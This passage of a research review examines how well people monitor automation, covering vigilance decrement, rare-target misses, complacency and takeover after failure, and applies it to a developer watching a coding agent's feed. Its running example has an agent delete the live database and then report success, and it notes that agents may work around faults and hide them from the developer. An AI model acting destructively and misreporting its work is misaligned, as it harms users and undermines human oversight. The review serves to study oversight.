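Sharpe and Tyndall argue that "perfect vigilance" is impossible because attention pulses several times a second, the brain networks behind it fluctuate, and some nerve cells need periodic recovery. In their view, soldiers and meditators with exceptional concentration manage these limits well but don't escape them.

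Even if these claims are true, they don't explain the decrement. Attention pulses in the first minute of a watch as well as the thirtieth, so pulsing alone can't make the thirtieth worse. Pulsing also matters little for a feed, because a momentary dip won't hide a command that stays on screen for several seconds. Nerve cells could tire and cause a decline over time, but that would be a form of depletion, and Sharpe and Tyndall don't connect it to the 15 or 30 minutes over which detection falls. Their explanation of exceptional performers is also hard to test, because any good result can be attributed to good management of the limit.

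Sharpe and colleagues make a more cautious case in their 2026 paper on ergonomics. They call a fixed ceiling on attention an "open empirical question" and accept that motivation has a real but modest effect. They also note that caffeine and the stimulant modafinil can substantially reduce the decrement without removing it. These drug effects are consistent with a biological influence, but every account here allows for one. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a theory in which the brain chemical norepinephrine helps to move people from a task that is no longer rewarding towards other things, which would be a biological mechanism for opportunity cost. A hard ceiling is also difficult to reconcile with Hopstaken's finding that participants recovered after two hours when the researchers offered a reward. Sharpe and colleagues advise against designing jobs around unbroken human attention, and this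 advice doesn't depend on the ceiling being biological.

### Predictions for someone reading a feed

All these theories come from simpler displays, so the predictions below are inferences from what each account assumes.

| Account | Which feed is worse | Effect of a rest | Effect of interest or pay | Effect of a phone nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | Dense | Restores detection | Better overall, same decline | Little, unless the person uses it |
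| Mindlessness | Sparse or repetitive | Helps by breaking the monotony | Helps | Unclear |
| Resource control | Sparse feeds invite wandering, but it costs more on dense ones | Helps if control recovers | Helps if it strengthens control | Little, since thoughts wander anyway |
| Opportunity cost | Whichever is less worth reading | Helps if it makes the feed more worthwhile than the alternatives | Smaller decline while the stakes stay high | Harmful even if untouched |
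| Imposed watch | Whichever leaves less control over the pace | Helps most if the watcher chooses when | Helps if the interest is the watcher's own | Unclear |

Researchers have tested density most often, in laboratory experiments, and the results conflict. *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering differs in arousal and executive vigilance tasks* (2021) reports that minds generally wander more on easier tasks, but that some experiments have found the reverse. The effect of density in an agent feed may depend on the feed's content. Forty routine file reads, for example, could make a feed both dense and monotonous, which would be bad for attention under almost every explanation.

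Rest helps, as Mackworth found with half-hour breaks, but this does little to distinguish the theories because they can all explain it. The length of the break probably matters. In Robison's study, the performance of students who received no feedback declined despite a ten-second pause after every block.

The evidence on pay favours opportunity cost over strict depletion, although ordinary rewards often raise performance without slowing its decline. The evidence on interest is less clear. In Schwartzman's experiment, students who reported more interest or motivation had steadier response times and a smaller rise in mind wandering, but their accuracy fell just as much as other students'. They gave those ratings after the task, when they may already have known how well they had done.

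None of these experiments tested the effect of having a phone within reach, although that would separate opportunity cost from depletion better than a rest does. Luna's data come closest, because about half of the participants did the test online in a place they chose. Their detection declined about as much as that of the laboratory participants. But the researchers had told them to silence their phones and turn off the radio and television, which removed the most tempting alternatives. A developer at work usually has a phone, a browser and other tasks available, so laboratory studies may underestimate how readily people stop paying attention to a feed.

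### Which accounts fit together

The opportunity cost and resource control accounts are easy to combine, since opportunity cost can explain why control weakens in the resource control account. Hancock's account is also compatible with them, because people are likely to value a task less when someone else has imposed it. Mindlessness could explain why detection is low throughout the watch, while another process explains why it declines. Esterman's group proposed this combination after an earlier experiment.

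Depletion is compatible with the other explanations only in a weaker form, because the claim that resources shrink during a watch contradicts the claim that they stay constant. But *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* (2019) lists energy use among the drawbacks that people may weigh when deciding whether to keep going. On that view, a person whose energy is running low can still use what is left when the task becomes important enough. This would explain why money restored only part of what Reteig's participants had lost. Most likely, much of the early decline is a withdrawal of attention that people can reverse, while some of the loss, particularly on long or difficult watches, requires rest.

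## How rare failures and reliable automation reduce checking

Only one of the 120 tool calls in the developer's run was harmful, and most runs would contain none. People miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, even early in a watch, before their attention has had time to decline. People also tend to check a system less when it usually works, which may be reasonable.

### When targets are rare

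Prevalence is the share of inspected items that are real signals. In the developer's run it was 1 in 120, or about 0.8%. Breast screening has a similarly low prevalence. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America. Most laboratory search tasks had put a target in at least half of the displays. In 2005 the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues made targets rare and found that people missed a much larger share of them.

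*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs) examined even rarer targets, using data from millions of searches in a game where players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The common and rare targets were different items, so some of the gap may reflect how familiar or visible they were.

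In a search task, the picture stays on the screen until the person decides to move on, so the task is more like answering a permission prompt or doing a review than watching a feed. Watching a feed is closer to a vigilance experiment, where signals soon disappear. Vigilance experiments also suggest that people find rare signals less often.

### Why people miss rare targets

As targets become rarer, people miss a larger share of them and usually raise fewer false alarms. The usual explanation is that rarity changes people's response criterion and leaves their sensitivity much the same. Caruso and colleagues call this a consistent finding, and an earlier meta-analysis by Todd Horowitz reached the same conclusion.

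Wolfe's group proposed that searchers use two thresholds, one for how much evidence they need before they call something a target and one for how long they search before giving up. Eye tracking supports the idea that people cut their searches short. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects in each picture and are quicker to answer that nothing is there. A user who has allowed hundreds of harmless commands might likewise stop reading the next one before reaching the database address at the end.

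Some misses may be hasty key presses. People could catch their own mistakes when experimenters let them correct their last answer. Being able to correct an answer afterwards is little help to a developer who has just allowed a deletion.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, conclude instead that people miss rare targets more often mainly because their minds wander, though rarity also has some direct influence. They had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers accounted for wandering, prevalence added little to their predictions of which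 targets each person would miss.

The claim that rare targets make minds wander is the experiment's weak point. The group with rare targets reported more mind wandering on displays that contained a target. But on displays without one, which made up 90% of what that group saw, the difference between groups was small and uncertain. If long runs of displays without targets bore people, the difference should appear there too. The experiment gives good reason to think that mind wandering contributes to misses, but it doesn't overturn two decades of evidence for a shift in criterion.

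Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells. When targets were rare, people became more cautious about reporting one, but only if they were told after each item whether they had been right. Repeated confirmation that nothing was there apparently teaches people not to expect a target. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead began to count borderline items as targets. But feedback can't be the whole cause, because Dewis's participants received none and still missed more of the rare targets.

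Someone overseeing an agent usually finds out within a minute if they wasted time by stopping a harmless command, but they may find out weeks later, or never, that they let a harmful one through. This difference probably makes people more likely to let commands through.

Expertise offers little protection against the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists, airport screeners and drivers all show it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Making people answer more slowly and having two people search together didn't help. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms.

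### Automation complacency

Unlike people doing a visual search, someone who supervises automation has a system that already does the job and usually does it well, which is a further reason to look less. Automation complacency means checking a reliable automated system less than its remaining failures warrant. People in aviation used the word "complacency" long before anyone had measured the behaviour. NASA's manual for classifying pilots' incident reports defined it as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance".

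*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic measurements. An earlier report from the same laboratory, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the design in detail. In a simple flight simulation, twenty-four adults used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks, while software monitored four gauges for malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. When the software caught one, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the person had ten seconds to notice the fault on the gauge and press a key.

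For some participants, the software caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For others, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions.

At first, the two groups caught a similar share of the malfunctions the software missed. People whose software varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of them. People whose software had constant reliability continued to catch few, and Parasuraman and colleagues found them substantially worse than the other group after about 20 minutes. The groups had been equally good at monitoring the gauges by hand, and they did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so neither skill nor effort spent on other tasks explains the gap. In the final 20 minutes, the software stopped detecting malfunctions. The constant-reliability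 group then improved but still caught fewer than the other group.

The software's consistency mattered, but the researchers were surprised to find that its level of reliability did not. Among people whose software had constant reliability, it made no difference whether the software missed two malfunctions per block or seven.

The effect also depended on people having another task. When they only had to monitor the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability had no effect. Most developers do other work while an agent runs, since being able to do so is a large part of its appeal.

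Two to seven failures every ten minutes is a high rate. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman studied an automated system that failed only once in a session. People were less likely to detect the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early. This is closer to the developer's position than any experiment with regular failures, and it combines the two problems, because the watcher has had no failures to practise on and has also been watching for a while.

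Experiments with drones give less clear results. In one simulation, 131 students each supervised four drones for two hours. Software recommended an answer to a question about each image the drones sent back, such as whether to authorise a strike on the tanks it had marked. The student had 20 or 30 seconds to confirm or change the answer, so the task was approving answers against a deadline rather than watching. The recommendations were right 86.7% of the time for one group and 60% for the other.

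Students sensibly agreed with the better software much more often, and they made more correct decisions with it. On the difficult tank images, students relied on the software less as time went on, although the researchers had expected fatigue to make them rely on it more. With the poorer software, their accuracy on those images fell after about 45 minutes and recovered only in the last 15 minutes, when they could see that the drones were nearly finished. Fatigue therefore doesn't always increase trust in automation, and it can make people ignore advice that would have helped them.

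### When looking less is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. A person with several things to watch has to look away from each of them most of the time, so some failures will happen while they are looking elsewhere. To show complacency, they argued, researchers must work out how often a person should have looked and then show that the person looked less often.

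In the 1960s, John Senders developed a way to calculate how often people should look at a dial. He started from a theorem in communications engineering. If the fastest component of a signal repeats W times a second, an observer sampling at regular intervals needs at least 2W samples a second to reconstruct the signal. A dial that changes slowly therefore needs few glances, and an observer who rarely looks at it is not being careless.

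*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders tested this. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The number of glances per second at each dial closely followed the formula 0.05 + 2.44W, which gives about one glance every four seconds for the slowest pointer (W = 0.08) and about 1.6 glances per second for the fastest (W = 0.64).

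People matched the theory less well when Senders used six dials. The formula became 0.18 + 0.61W, so they looked at the slowest dial more than three times as often as the theorem required and at the fastest only half as often. Senders thought they might have forgotten where the slow pointers were and looked again.

Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and modern eye tracking. The overall pattern was similar, but the students looked at dials according to each pointer's position and speed rather than at fixed intervals. How often they looked was also closer to the theoretical rates when the fast dials were in the middle of the display, where looking took less effort.

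This strategy works because a pointer drifts towards its limit, so an observer who sees a safe reading can look away for a while. An agent feed usually gives no such warning before a harmful command. If the developer had checked the feed in the thirteenth minute and found everything in order, they would have learned almost nothing about what the agent would do in the fourteenth.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies Moray and Inagaki's test to earlier data from a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the way with the lowest penalty. People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than the model's optimum, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. The model's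 optimum also doesn't depend on the automation's reliability, perhaps because a person who wants to catch every failure within a few seconds has to keep looking even when failures are rare.

Parasuraman's results are still hard to explain as efficient sampling. The software with varying reliability missed an average of 4.5 of the 16 malfunctions in each block, while the two constant versions missed two and seven. If people had looked at the gauges in proportion to the number of failures, detection in the varying group should have fallen between the two constant groups, but it was higher than in both. It may be rational to check more when reliability keeps changing, in order to track how well the software is doing. That might justify less checking by people whose software missed two malfunctions per block, but it does little to justify it for people whose software missed seven in every block.

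The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks while also supervising the software, but they specified no penalty for missing a malfunction. Nobody can therefore calculate exactly how much checking was right, or how far short of it people fell. The experiment does show that steady automation reduces checking, and it provides good evidence that some people checked too little.

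*Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) presents an economic model that leads to a similar prediction without assuming carelessness. People in the model can process only a limited amount of information, so they plan for the situations in which planning is worthwhile. They end up unprepared for a situation that is unlikely and calls for an action unrelated to what they normally do. The developer's position fits both conditions, since the right response to almost every tool call is to do nothing. A third condition, that each person gains more from an action when others take it too, fits less well.

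### What reading a step is worth

Whether the developer should read each step depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that a step is harmful, h the chance that someone who reads a harmful step notices the problem in time to stop it, L the loss that stopping it prevents, and r the cost of reading. Reading pays on average when

p × h × L > r

Suppose, for illustration, that one step in 2,000 is harmful, a developer who reads every step catches half of the harmful ones, and each one that gets through takes five hours, or 18,000 seconds, to repair. Reading a step then saves an average of 18,000 × 0.5 ÷ 2,000 = 4.5 seconds. If each step takes five seconds to read, the developer spends ten minutes reading a 120-step run to save an average of nine minutes of repair work.

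If the repair takes fifty hours, the same five seconds of reading saves 45 seconds on average. The developer should now read every step, even though harmful steps are as rare as before and look the same. Whether to stop checking therefore depends on the repair time as well as on how rare harmful steps are.

People seem to give rarity more weight than it has in this sum. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards made people better at finding rare targets, but when reward and prevalence conflicted, prevalence had the stronger effect. This suggests that a high L won't fully make up for a low p in people's behaviour, although searching for targets in a laboratory differs from protecting a customer database.

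h is unlikely to stay at 50% throughout a watch. The table shows the average saving from reading one step as h falls, still with one harmful step in 2,000. Reading a step takes five seconds in every case.

| Harmful steps caught when read (h) | Five-hour repair | Eight-hour repair | Fifty-hour repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 seconds | 7.2 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 40% | 3.6 seconds | 5.8 seconds | 36 seconds |
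| 30% | 2.7 seconds | 4.3 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 20% | 1.8 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 18 seconds |

If a repair takes eight hours, reading is worth the effort at the start of the watch but not once h drops below about 35%. The opportunity-cost account holds that people withdraw attention from tasks that no longer seem worth the effort. If this is right, a falling h could lead people to read less carefully, which would lower h further.

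When a harmful step would take fifty hours to repair, reading is worth the developer's time even if it catches only 20% of such steps. It can still be a poor safeguard, because the other 80% get through. This calculation counts only the developer's own hours. If customers bear some of the loss, L should be larger than the loss the developer may feel.

Some steps are also more dangerous than others. Suppose that six of the 120 steps in a run delete or overwrite something, and that these six carry all the risk. Each of them then has a 1 in 100 chance of causing harm, instead of 1 in 2,000. Even with the five-hour repair, reading one of them saves 90 seconds on average. The developer could read just these six in half a minute and get the whole nine-minute benefit.

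Selective reading is therefore far better than reading everything, provided that the reader can spot the dangerous steps at a glance and still understand them. In the developer's run, the deletion command was easy to spot, but it looked wrong only to someone who remembered the two addresses in the settings file. A selective reader would have skipped the step that opened that file, because it was harmless. The value of h for a step depends on which earlier steps the person has read, which the simple formula leaves out.

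A developer who reads a step and has a doubt about it must still decide whether to interrupt the agent. If a needless interruption wastes one minute, a harmful step wastes five hours, and stopping prevents the whole loss, the developer should stop the agent whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 300. If that chance starts at 1 in 2,000, a detail about seven times as common in harmful steps as in harmless ones is enough to justify stopping. Some caution about interrupting is therefore justified when harmful steps are rare, but a developer who waits until they are fairly sure of harm is waiting much too long.

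All of this assumes that the developer knows p, which takes a long time to learn from experience when failures are rare. If one step in 2,000 is harmful and harmful steps occur at random, a developer has a 36% chance of encountering none in 17 runs of 120 steps. If the true rate were twice as high, the chance would still be 13%, and reading would save nine seconds per step instead of 4.5. So after 17 clean runs, a developer still can't reliably tell whether the agent's steps are worth reading.

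## What people lose when they only monitor

A developer who stops the agent in time still has to take over a job that has just gone wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained that operators of automated industrial plants find this hard because automation leaves them the most difficult cases and takes away the practice that would help with them.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

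Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection. The operator must also watch the automated part and take over when it fails. When that happens, something is usually wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. But the machine now does the routine work that used to keep the operator in practice.

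Manual skill fades without use. Experienced operators change a plant's output with a few well-timed adjustments, and it moves smoothly to its new level. Inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has only been monitoring may have become inexperienced again. If the output then swings, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own control is clumsy.

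Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, and people acquire it mainly by trying things and seeing the results. In 1983 some people already worried that automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Developers who learned to program before they had agents may be in a similar position to those operators.

A different loss can happen within a single shift. Operators controlling a plant remember its latest readings, what they expect it to do next, and what they have decided to do about it. This mental picture takes time to build, and manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over at once has to act without it. A developer who wrote code by hand last week has probably lost little skill, but may still lack a picture of this run, including which later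 steps relied on the deleted rows.

Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor properly. Citing Mackworth, she called it impossible to attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. This overstates Mackworth's results, since detection on the clock test declined but did not stop. She had a better argument, which applies even to people who stay attentive. If a computer decides faster than a person and considers more factors, she wrote, monitoring it is "an impossible task". The person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable, even though the designers may have installed the computer because they considered human judgement inadequate.

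Coding agents fit this argument only in part. A developer can understand most shell commands, but not necessarily at the agent's pace or without knowing why the agent ran them. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control. This warning applies more directly to coding agents, because when an agent works around a broken component, the finished work may hide the problem from the developer.

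Bainbridge's paper ends its discussion of training with what may be the "final irony": the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most investment in operator training. Bainbridge drew on plant experience and a few studies, and did not measure how much people lose by monitoring. Experiments in the 1990s tried to measure that loss.

### Perceiving, understanding and anticipating

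Much of that work used situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined in 1988. Its three levels are perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and anticipating what will happen next. In the fourteenth minute of the example run, a developer who reaches only the first level sees the database address in the command. A developer at the second level realises that it is the live database, and one at the third expects customer records to disappear when the command runs.

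Researchers often measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation, hiding the displays and asking participants about the current situation. They then compare the answers with the simulator's records. Kaber (2000), in *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, describes a version for airline pilots with about 45 questions, of which 20 test perception, 16 comprehension and 9 projection into the future. With these questions, researchers can distinguish a pilot who doesn't know the altitude from one who knows it but hasn't grasped what it implies.

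This difference mattered in the crash of an American Airlines flight near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Endsley (2000), in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, describes how the crew accepted a late change of runway and entered "R" into the flight computer to select a navigation point called Rozo. In the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned left, away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice they were off course, then several minutes to work out what had happened. They turned back but continued to descend. According to Endsley, the pilots knew their altitude but gave no sign of knowing how close they were to the terrain.

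Endsley classifies the crew's confusion about the automation as a loss of understanding. But the crew were also short of time, and their display showed no terrain, so we can't tell from the accident alone how much of the confusion came from letting a computer fly. An experiment can keep the displays the same and change only how much the person does.

### Watching an expert system choose a route

Endsley and Esin Kiris published such an experiment in 1995. Participants made decisions in a car navigation task, some of them with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. The researchers compared five levels of control:

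- The participant decided without help.
- The system recommended an option and the participant decided.
- The system chose, but needed the participant's consent to act.
- The system chose and acted unless the participant vetoed its choice.
- The system chose and acted, and the participant had no say.

Requiring consent resembles a permission prompt, and acting unless vetoed resembles an agent feed.

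The expert system then failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves. Those who had been using full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually throughout, an example of the out-of-the-loop performance problem. The problem was smaller for people at the intermediate levels of automation, who had kept some part in the decisions.

Participants with lower situation awareness also tended to be slower after the failure. Automation reduced some of the three levels of awareness more than others. People who had used the expert system had evidently read the display, because they knew the basic facts about as well as those who had worked by hand, but they were worse at understanding what the facts meant.

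Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People watching a system choose a route can follow along without comparing the options or working out what each fact implies, as they would have to if they were choosing it themselves. If participants had simply stopped paying attention, as in a vigilance decrement or automation complacency, they should have known fewer of the facts. Poorer feedback could not explain the result, because everyone saw the same information. The workload was low, so people had not been too busy to think.

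This conclusion comes from ruling out alternatives, not from observing how people thought, so another cause remains possible. Memory research makes the conclusion more plausible, however. In 1978, Slamecka and Graf described the generation effect, in which people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it.

If the explanation is right, a developer can read the whole feed with full attention and still be poorly prepared to take over. They may remember that the agent opened a settings file with two database addresses, but not have worked out which later commands depended on the choice between them. A rest or a louder alarm would help little, because the developer hasn't missed anything on the screen.

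### Which part of the task to keep

Endsley and David Kaber then studied which parts of a task people need to keep doing to recover well. Their 1999 paper, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divides a task into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They defined ten levels of automation by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both.

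In an experiment reported in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), thirty students saw coloured boxes moving at different speeds towards a deadline in the centre of a screen. Eliminating a box earned a reward, and letting one reach the deadline brought a penalty. The students could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times and left the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times and tested the student's situation awareness.

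The table gives four of the ten levels.

| Level | Generates options | Selects | Implements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action support | Person | Person | Both | High output in normal running, better recovery |
| Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer | High output in normal running, poor recovery |
| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Few missed boxes, better understanding, poor recovery |
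| Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better understanding |

During normal operation, the students benefited most when the computer helped carry out their choices. After a failure, they recovered better if they had been doing part of that work themselves. Recovery was worst after batch processing and automated decision making, the two levels of automation that required students to queue boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley suggest that students at these levels were thinking about future boxes and ignoring what was happening now. A developer who writes the next three requests while the agent works on the current one could have the same problem.

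The results for situation awareness match the navigation experiment less closely. Again only understanding differed between levels, but this time it was better when the computer selected the option or shared in selecting it, better even than under manual control. The researchers attribute this to students having less to do and therefore more time to take in the situation. The navigation task left people with little work, whereas the boxes kept them busy, so automation may improve understanding when it relieves an overloaded person and reduce it when it leaves someone with nothing to work out.

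Good understanding also didn't ensure a quick recovery, since students using automated decision making understood the task comparatively well but were among the slowest to regain control. In supervisory control, the level most like watching an agent, the computer did everything except the monitoring, which it shared with the student, yet students' recovery was not among the two worst. The experiment therefore doesn't support a simple rule that people recover more slowly the less they do. Taking over was also far easier than it would be for the developer. The failures came often and lasted only a minute, and the students only had to resume a simple task, with no damage to trace or half-finished work to understand.

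### The harder they fall

Individual experiments like these are small and their results conflict, so Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation. A system has a higher degree if it does more of a given stage of the work or takes on later stages. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out.

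The researchers then used a rank correlation called Kendall's tau to test whether performance rose or fell with the degree of automation, and averaged the values across experiments. A tau of +1 means that a measure always rises with more automation, −1 that it always falls, and 0 that it has no consistent direction.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
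| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped with routine work but harmed performance when people had to do the task by hand again. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The evidence that more automation reduced workload and situation awareness was weaker. Five of the 11 experiments on situation awareness pointed towards a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

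The trade-off seemed sharpest between systems that only analyse information and systems that also select an action. In six experiments that spanned both kinds of system, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues therefore recommend that people stay involved in selecting and carrying out actions wherever their ability to take over is a serious concern. A coding agent does far more than analyse information, since it also gathers the information, chooses each command and runs it.

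The figure of −0.90 is uncertain because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers, including Onnasch, ran both. The method also records only whether one system did significantly better than another, not by how much, so a two-second delay and a two-minute delay could count the same. The meta-analysis gives reasonable evidence for the direction of the trade-off but no estimate of how much slower a watcher will be.

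### Professionals in a simulated power plant

Most of the participants were also students learning an unfamiliar task. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. Routine performance improved with more automation in one of those four, worsened in another and showed no effect in the other two. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the trade-off may hold for simple work, but they see little evidence of it in complex jobs.

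They had reached this view partly by reanalysing older studies in nuclear plant simulators. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) presents one in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators stood by to help when systems failed. The researchers identified 17 episodes in which operators had probably fallen out of the loop, but after process experts examined these, the researchers concluded that performance had not dropped as expected. In another study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without harming performance after a failure. Most participants in that study were engineers, not licensed operators, and they could choose not to use the automation.

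The clearest challenge to the lumberjack effect came from a study of licensed crews in a full-scale simulator. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) compared manual procedures with three degrees of computer support. The crews first spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system, and one valve stuck open. Later disturbances involved the same valve again, and the crews had to stop the leak with a second valve. More automation had no detectable effect on how well they handled the failure or on their workload. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it would decline.

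Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) dispute this interpretation in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They object that the failed part was a valve, not the computer that guided the crews through the procedures. A working computer might well help people manage a faulty valve. They also note that the study had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the two sides of the trade-off.

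Their objection to the awareness measure is also persuasive. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers checked whether experts agreed. But an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The crews' own ratings also fitted the lumberjack effect, since they reported poorer cooperation with the system and more trouble staying in the loop when there was more automation.

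Jamieson and Skraaning answered most of these points. They added data from two more scenarios, which gave the analysis a statistical power of 0.94, and still found no effect on response time or task performance. Power is the chance of detecting an effect of an assumed size, so a large effect on those measures now looks unlikely. They suggested that the poor ratings might reflect unfamiliarity with new automation. They also argued that researchers define automation failure too narrowly, because serious accidents can happen when faulty sensors send bad data to software that is otherwise working as designed. In their own scenario, the crews did have to deal with an automated procedure that could not continue because of the stuck valve.

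This reply supports their case for failures that begin outside the automation, but it doesn't answer the objection that the computer made no mistake. The developer's agent chose the wrong database, carried on and reported success. A closer comparison would be a crew whose computer had closed the wrong valve and marked the step as complete.

Evidence from nuclear work is also mixed. Tao (2021) tested automated emergency procedures and reported good performance and lower workload at a high level of automation, but reduced situation awareness. Findings may differ partly because researchers measure awareness in different ways.

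Developers may face the trade-off even if licensed crews escape it. The crews knew the plant, worked as a team and had written procedures for when something went wrong. A developer who stops an agent is often alone with code they didn't write, and has to work out the recovery procedure as well as carry it out.

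## What happens when pilots and drivers must take over

Airline pilots and drivers both have trouble taking over from automation, but not always with the same part of the task. Pilots have extensive training, work in pairs and often have minutes to deal with a problem, while drivers may have only seconds and most have no special training in supervising a car.

### What pilots think about while the computer flies

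Supporters of cockpit automation hoped it would free pilots from small adjustments and let them think ahead. In *Thoughts in flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) tested this with 18 Boeing 747 pilots during a simulated descent towards New York's Kennedy airport. Every two minutes, the pilots said whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something else to do with the flight, or something unrelated, such as dinner. They had to cross two points on the route at set altitudes. They could let the flight computer plan and fly the descent, or decide for themselves when to descend and dial in each altitude.

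When the computer managed the descent, pilots thought less about the task at hand (27% of answers, versus 50% without it) and more about the rest of the flight (56% versus 29%), much as supporters of automation had hoped. Unrelated thoughts were about as common with the computer managing the descent (18%) as without it (21%). They depended more on whether the pilots had anything to do, appearing in 25% of answers when nobody was operating the automation's controls and 2% when someone was. They were also more common when the descent was going well (21%) than when the pilots were about to miss a target (7%).

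The comparison between levels of automation is weak because the pilots chose which level to use, and only 24 of the 144 answers came from the lower one. The difference between when pilots' hands were busy and when they were idle is much larger. A developer watching an agent has nothing to do with their hands for the whole run, and most runs go well.

### The second pair of eyes

In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines flight became absorbed in a failed indicator light and didn't notice they were descending into the Everglades. Airlines then redefined the two pilots' roles so that one flies and the other mainly monitors. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, studied 16 pilots in the monitoring role, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Monitoring pilots have to make a callout as the aircraft climbs or descends to an assigned altitude, and these pilots missed 35 of 142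 callouts (25%). Only one pilot made them all.

Pilots did no worse on the third callout of a flight segment than on the first. This doesn't contradict the laboratory decrement, because the segments averaged only 16.5 minutes and other duties regularly interrupted the monitoring. Those duties also led pilots to miss callouts. They made 82% of callouts when they were only monitoring, but 42% when they were talking or operating equipment. A callout is also a routine duty that pilots expect, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well they would notice an unexpected fault.

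The pilots reported unrelated thoughts 36% of the time. Casner and Schooler suggest that the pilots had some control over this and saved such thoughts for moments when no callout was coming up. During the approach to the airport, the pilots reported 32 of their 38 unrelated thoughts (84%) at such moments. But the researchers also asked about the pilots' thoughts at such moments 81 out of 110 times (74%), so most of this pattern would have appeared even if the pilots' minds had wandered at random.

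At the highest level of automation, the flying pilot and the monitoring pilot both mostly watched the computer fly, and they spent similar amounts of time on other duties. Yet people reported unrelated thoughts 21% of the time as the flying pilot and 41% as the monitoring pilot. Casner and Schooler suspect that the monitoring role makes people feel less involved. It isn't clear which pilot a developer using an AI agent resembles, because the developer set the task and is responsible for the result, but the agent does all the work.

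### Which flying skills fade

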